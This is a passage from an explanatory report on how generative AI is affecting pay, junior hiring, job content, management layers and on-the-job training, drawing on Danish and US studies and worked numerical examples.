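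This is strong evidence that using a chatbot had not changed a person's pay by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that AI had not changed pay in the occupation. If AI makes every office clerk easier to replace, employers may offer less to all of them, whether or not they use it, and a comparison of users with non-users would miss the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations together accounted for a steady 20 per cent of both hours worked and earnings in Denmark. If pay in these occupations had fallen far behind, their share of earnings would have dropped relative to their share of hours.

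Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since 2022, most often into IT support or clerical work. Earnings for those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed workers. People usually change occupation when the new job pays better, so AI may not have caused the faster growth. These moves were also too few to affect the average.

In newer Danish data, employers appear to be reducing hiring but not changing pay. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 per cent further below its earlier trend than employment at firms that did not use AI. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff. Wages did not respond to AI adoption.

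Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, where the three economists work, thinks the people these firms would have hired found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). That would help explain why pay held up, because an employer can't easily pay less while other firms are still hiring. In the United States, by contrast, exposed workers have been moving between jobs much less often.

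### Advertised pay and experience

Advertised pay has risen faster in exposed occupations than in others. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that advertised US pay rose by 46 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 25 per cent in the least exposed between the start of 2021 and September 2026. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* reports that advertised pay in Indiana also rose faster in exposed jobs, although the number of adverts for those jobs fell more steeply.

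Indeed's analysis suggests that much of the rise in advertised pay in exposed occupations came from employers asking for more experience. After an adjustment for the mix of jobs, advertised pay in these occupations was 5.7 per cent higher than expected after ChatGPT's release. The figure was 4.7 per cent when the analysts compared the same job titles over time. It fell to 2.4 per cent, which could be due to chance, when they also allowed for the experience that employers asked for. Tech Times UK reports another explanation, that firms are competing for people with AI skills. But Indeed's exposed group contains whole fields such as software, marketing and banking, and most adverts in those fields are not for AI specialists.

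A shift towards experienced staff can raise average advertised pay while pay for beginners falls. Suppose a firm advertises five junior posts at $25 an hour and five senior ones at $45, an average of $35. The next year it advertises only two junior posts, at $23, and five senior ones, still at $45. Advertised junior pay has fallen by 8 per cent, but the average advertised wage has risen by almost 11 per cent, to $38.71.

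J. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed, another regional branch of the US central bank, found no direct link between exposure and pay overall in a February 2026 analysis, but he did find signs of greater pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience, 凤凰网 reports. People in these jobs rely less on tacit knowledge, so AI can replace long-serving staff almost as easily as newcomers. This would explain why junior workers over 40 lost as much as younger ones in Revelio's data. Extra years in the job may therefore not protect the pay of data entry keyers, while accountants may be better protected because their work depends more on experience.

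### Why the results differ

The studies measure different people's pay and compare it with different things:

| Source | Whose pay | Compared with | Result for exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, official data | Everyone in the job | Less exposed jobs in the same industry | 4.9% behind by 2025 |
| Azar and colleagues, Revelio | People starting new posts | Less exposed jobs in the same firm | 10.8% behind by 2026 |
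| Edlich and Slok | Everyone in the job | All other occupations | 6.7% behind, but under 2% at other cut-offs |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Stayers and new hires, base salary only | Less exposed jobs | Little difference |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users | Non-users in the same occupation | No difference above 2% by the end of 2024 |
| Tech Times UK, on Indeed | Job adverts | Less exposed adverts across the economy | 5.7% ahead, or 2.4% with experience held equal |

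Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Indeed compares software and banking jobs with nursing, food service and cleaning, while the Revelio estimates compare jobs within the same firm. If technology firms raise pay for all their staff by the same percentage, pay growth in exposed jobs looks stronger in Indeed's figures, but the Revelio estimates do not change. A programmer's pay can therefore grow faster than a nurse's but more slowly than that of less exposed colleagues.

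Pay cuts usually reach new hires first, because employers can lower an offer more easily than an existing salary. In an office of 100 people that replaces 15 a year, a 10 per cent cut in starting pay lowers average pay by only about 1.5 per cent in the first year. This helps to explain why the loss is larger in starting pay than in the official data, which cover everyone.

It does not explain why starting salaries for young hires showed no clear link with exposure in the payroll records. Those records show what firms actually paid, while starting pay in Revelio is partly an estimate. But posted pay in Revelio, which is not an estimate, also fell behind. The payroll study covers all industries and uses broader job categories, while the Revelio comparisons are made firm by firm. Nobody has yet applied the same comparison to both sets of records, so the conflict is unresolved.

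Pay also adjusts slowly. Most workers in the Danish survey negotiate with their employer once a year, so they would have had only about two chances to gain or lose from AI by December 2024. The loss in starting pay in Revelio's data more than doubled between 2024 and the first half of 2026, after the Danish pay records for chatbot users end. If AI is the cause, linking the Danish survey to pay for 2026 could show an effect that the earlier data missed. The central bank found that wages had not responded by late 2025, which makes this less likely for Denmark, but American workers have less protection from collective agreements and, recently, fewer other jobs to move to.

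## How are the remaining jobs and career ladders changing?

Employment and pay figures show how many people do a job and what they earn, but not whether the job is still the same. An accounts department could keep all its clerks but have them check an AI agent's work, or keep its experienced clerks but stop recruiting the trainees who would one day replace them. To detect such changes, researchers use job adverts, online CVs and surveys of workers.

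### Fewer juniors at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses Revelio data on about 281,000 firms to compare US firms that adopted generative AI with those that did not. Revelio's starting-pay figures showed the largest losses for junior jobs.

Nobody has a full list of firms that use AI, so the researchers searched job adverts for "GenAI integrators", people a firm hires to build generative AI into its own work. A keyword search narrowed almost 199 million adverts to about 603,000, and a language model picked out the 132,000 that described such a role. Any firm that had placed at least one of these by March 2025 counts as an adopter. Adopters make up only 3.7 per cent of the firms, but they are large and account for 16 per cent of the jobs. Firms whose staff use ChatGPT without any formal project count as non-adopters,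 which probably makes the measured difference between the two groups too small.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed much the same path at the adopters and at other firms. In early 2023 it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at the adopters, as it had since 2015. The junior losses were mostly in the occupations most exposed to AI.

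The fall came from reduced hiring, as in the payroll records. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter, relative to other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80 per cent reduction, which is misleading because it appears to be based on the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter. Adopters hire around 30 people a quarter, half of them juniors, so the cut is closer to 25 per cent. That also fits the fall in employment better. Departures fell by about one junior a quarter, partly offsetting the drop in hiring, so an average adopter with 225 juniors would have ended up with 17 or 18 fewer after six quarters, or 8 per cent.

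Junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most of them had advertised for an AI integrator. This timing casts doubt on the claim that AI was already doing the juniors' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers expected AI to take over junior tasks and stopped recruiting juniors in advance, because not hiring is cheaper than dismissing people later. They cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. If managers overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover.

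The adopters may also have been cutting back for other reasons. Almost a quarter of them are in the information industry, which includes many technology firms that hired heavily during the pandemic, compared with 6 per cent of other firms. But the decline remained when Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for anything that affected juniors across a whole industry. They also found that junior employment started to fall about two quarters after a firm's first integrator advert and was 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. Their check on interest rates is less reassuring, because it tests how adopters responded to rate surprises between 2015 and 2021, when rates never rose as fast as they did in 2022.

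### Rewriting the jobs that remain

To see how the remaining junior jobs have changed, Hosseini and Lichtinger also matched 355,000 job adverts from 1,000 firms to O\*NET tasks and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. At firms that adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became less common in junior adverts but not in senior ones, although the estimates for juniors alone are only borderline. They found no sign that juniors were using AI to take on tasks that seniors used to do.

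Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, separate two ways firms can move away from exposed work. Firms can advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, or keep advertising the same jobs with different tasks. The sample is 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model listed the tasks in each advert and another judged each task by the Eloundou rules, so every advert has its own exposure score. For example, an advert for a shop assistant scored 0.07 and one for a technical consultant scored 0.87.

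Suppose half of all adverts are for analysts, with a score of 0.6, and half are for drivers, with a score of 0.2. The average score is 0.4. Later only 40 per cent are for analysts, and employers have rewritten those adverts so that they score 0.5. The average falls to 0.32. The change in the mix alone would have lowered it by 0.04, and the rewriting alone by 0.05. The total fall is 0.08 instead of 0.09 because the rewritten adverts also became a smaller share of all adverts.

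The table shows how Wang and colleagues divide the changes since the third quarter of 2023. The percentages are shares of all the movement, up or down, in each group.

| Level in the advert | Different mix of jobs | Same jobs, different tasks | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| All adverts | 52% | 39% | 9% |

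Rewriting mattered most at the intermediate level, which includes every advert not clearly marked junior or senior and makes up 87 per cent of the sample. The content of ordinary jobs therefore seems to have changed more than that of junior or senior ones.

All these changes are small. Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. The study relies on dates and doesn't measure which firms use AI, and an employer can reword an advert without changing the job. The mix of senior adverts began to shift in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI can't have started that change. Wang and colleagues cite Iscenko and Millet, who found that junior and senior adverts in highly exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI particularly threatens juniors, although counting adverts for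 whole occupations could miss a difference between firms that use AI and firms that don't.

### What European workers report

In a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12 per cent said they used AI such as ChatGPT at work (Henseke 2026, *From Exposure to Adoption*). The share ranged from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones.

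But people may take up AI because their jobs were already changing. To test this, Henseke grouped workers who use computers by country and broad occupation, such as clerical staff in Spain. In groups where the share of AI users was 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers reporting lost tasks was 1.9 points higher. When Henseke compared each occupation only with the same occupation in other countries, the difference shrank to 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the original link therefore came from differences between occupations. IT specialists, for instance, use AI a lot, and all kinds of other technology change their work too.

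The link with new tasks was stronger, at 6.5 points, and held up better under further checks. It was still 2.1 points after Henseke controlled for differences between occupations and between countries. It became indistinguishable from zero only in a stricter test, based on the AI use predicted from an occupation's exposure and how common AI was in the country.

This is weak evidence that AI leaves tasks unchanged. The margin of error on the 0.3 points runs from about 2.5 points fewer to 3.2 points more, which includes the original 1.9. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when few people used AI at work. The survey also covers only people with jobs, so it leaves out any graduates who weren't hired because their tasks had gone. Henseke's result and the American evidence on junior hiring could both be right.

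How much a job changes may depend on the employer. Henseke cites Danish research in which 8 per cent of chatbot users had entirely new tasks because of AI, but 17 per cent did where employers actively promoted it. In the European survey, workers in exposed occupations were more likely to use AI if they had a say in how their workplace was run. Repetitive work made no clear difference.

### Why it matters whether AI can work alone

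Experiments usually find that AI helps inexperienced workers most, yet firms that adopt it seem to hire fewer of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) explain this by distinguishing AI that can do the work itself from AI that can only advise a person.

In one model, people differ in how much they know, and problems differ in how hard they are. People who know less do the everyday work and pass the problems they can't solve to people who know more, as associates at a law firm pass hard questions to partners. IESE points out that better associates tend to work with better partners, so they earn more partly because of who helps them.

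Suppose a novice in a support centre takes 100 enquiries a week and can settle 40. She passes the other 60 to a supervisor, who knows enough to settle 80 of the 100, so together they settle 80. The supervisor can deal with 300 such questions a week, which is enough to help five novices, and the team settles 400 enquiries.

Now the firm buys AI agents that can each settle 50 enquiries in 100 without help. Each agent passes on only 50, so the supervisor can help six agents, which settle 480 enquiries with the supervisor's help. If computing is cheap, the firm moves the supervisor to the agents. The novices then have to ask a colleague who knows less than the supervisor, and they compete with agents that settle more enquiries unaided than they do. The table shows this case and two others.

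| Kind of AI | What the supervisor does | Who helps the novice | Enquiries she settles, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helps novices | The supervisor | 80 |
| Settles 50, works alone | Helps AI agents | A colleague who could settle 60 | 60 |
| Settles 50, can only advise | Helps novices | The supervisor | 80 |
| Settles 90, works alone | Answers customers | The AI | 90 |

A novice without a supervisor could settle 50 enquiries instead of 40 with help from an AI that can only advise. Such an AI does not compete for novices' work or take their supervisors away, and it is cheap to use because its owner can't earn money by having it answer customers instead. A very capable agent that can work alone can help novices too, because it gives better advice than their supervisors did. The most knowledgeable people do best when AI can work alone, since they can hand it the routine work and keep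 the hard cases.

According to IESE, the least knowledgeable workers become the most vulnerable as AI gains autonomy, but this omits that very capable AI agents help them. Ide and Talamàs also find that total output is higher when AI can work alone. Restricting AI to giving advice would therefore protect novices but leave everyone else worse off.

Everybody in the model finds work, either alone or in a firm, so the model can't show novices losing their jobs. A real support centre gets a limited number of enquiries. If AI agents can settle 90 per cent of them, the centre may not need novices at all, however good the advice they could get.

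### Customer support as a test

In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's customer support experiment, an AI assistant that could only advise staff raised productivity by 14 per cent. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, novices gained most, as Ide and Talamàs's model predicts.

The experiment could not show what would happen to novices' jobs, because staff kept the same tasks. Suppose ten juniors spend 40 per cent of their time on simple enquiries, and a chatbot takes over all of them. The remaining work would need only six juniors. If an AI assistant then made each junior 14 per cent more productive, it would need about 5.3. A tool that helps novices in an experiment can therefore reduce the number a company hires, unless customers ask for more help or juniors take over some of the seniors' cases.

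The experiment tests only the part of the model about AI that gives advice. The evidence on AI that answers customers by itself is indirect. The number of US customer service representatives has fallen and their average pay has risen slightly. This would fit chatbots replacing the least experienced staff, but companies moving junior posts abroad would produce the same figures.

### Fewer layers of management?

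If AI takes over the routine work and some of the supervision, firms may need fewer managers as well as fewer juniors. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) works out when a firm would profit from removing a whole layer of management. Suppose a firm has 64 clerks and everyone above them oversees four people. It needs 16 supervisors, four managers and a head. If AI lets each of them oversee eight people, it needs only eight supervisors, who report directly to the head.

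In the model, this happens only if removing the layer does not raise total costs, including the expected cost of errors. The paper does not test this on real firms, and the limited evidence available suggests the opposite. IESE cites earlier research in which firms that adopted AI wanted more managers, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that senior employment kept growing at firms that adopted AI. However, they count employees from associate level up as senior, so that group could grow while middle management shrank.

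### From producing to checking

People who keep their jobs may spend more of their time correcting what AI produces. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that this is already happening to freelancers. Clients use AI for routine work, find faults in the result and hire a freelancer to fix it, for less than they used to pay for original work.

Translators went through this change before ChatGPT, when many moved to correcting machine drafts at lower rates per word. The rate can fall by a larger percentage than the working time, because mistranslations in fluent sentences are hard to spot. If a client pays 40 per cent less per word and the work takes only 20 per cent less time, the translator's hourly pay falls by 25 per cent.

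Rajpal expects two further losses. Writers who spend their days correcting a machine's errors get less practice at writing, and freelancers have no employer to train them. As AI improves, it will also need less correction, so these writers could lose the checking work after their old skills have faded.

The argument is plausible, but this short position paper relies on interviews Rajpal has not yet published and contains no figures on freelancers' pay. Also, in Autor and Thompson's model, pay rises when only the expert tasks are left, and finding a subtle mistake in a contract takes about as much knowledge as writing one.

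Which of them is right probably depends on whether the buyer can recognise good checking. An accounts manager soon finds out if a clerk has approved duplicate invoices, because suppliers' statements no longer agree with the ledger. A client who commissions a translation into a language she can't read may never find out what the checker missed, so she has little reason to pay for a better checker. Rajpal also cites an experimental finding that people pay less for work done with AI, even when its quality is the same, because they think it took less effort.

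### How will juniors learn?

People have also learned their trade by doing routine work. A clerk who matches invoices for two years finds out which suppliers deliver less than ordered and which errors are worth chasing, and she later needs this tacit knowledge to settle disputes. If an AI agent does the matching, she never sees those cases. Sampsa Samila of IESE asks where the experts would then come from.

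Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a theory by Garicano and Rayo in which junior workers do routine tasks in exchange for training. Suppose a trainee's salary is $60,000 a year, the time senior colleagues spend teaching her costs another $20,000, and her routine work is worth $80,000, so the firm breaks even. If AI can do the same work for $10,000, her work is worth only that much to the firm, which then loses $70,000 a year by employing her. It could recover the money once she is skilled, but by then she may have left for a competitor that can pay more because it trains nobody.

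Each firm can therefore hope to hire experts trained by other firms, but they can't all do so. The shortage would also take years to appear, because today's senior workers are already trained.

If AI does the simple work, firms could train juniors by starting them on harder work sooner. Ide and Talamàs mention a 2022 survey of merger lawyers in which AI had taken over tasks such as document review, and juniors had moved on to legal analysis and dealing with clients. The evidence from customer support is also somewhat encouraging, since the AI assistant there seems to have helped novices mainly by teaching them faster.

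Other evidence is less encouraging. Ide and Talamàs also cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts and senior partners now work together less because AI has taken over tasks that used to bring them into contact. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, firms that adopted AI did not add senior tasks to their adverts for junior jobs. They promoted juniors at a rate about 4 per cent higher, but with 9 per cent fewer juniors, that would still mean roughly 5 per cent fewer promotions.

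AI can do some of the teaching, but a learner may not notice when it is wrong. Rajpal cites a study of freelancers who used AI to plan their learning and explore new skills. They did not trust it as their main teacher because it was inconsistent and they had to check its answers.

A firm can also have juniors do work by hand purely for practice. A trainee clerk could process 100 awkward invoices a month and compare her answers with the AI agent's. At 20 minutes each and $30 an hour, this costs $1,000 a month, not counting the time spent discussing her mistakes. The firm used to get this practice free, because somebody had to process the invoices anyway. A manager who expects AI to also settle supplier disputes within a few years has little reason to pay for it.
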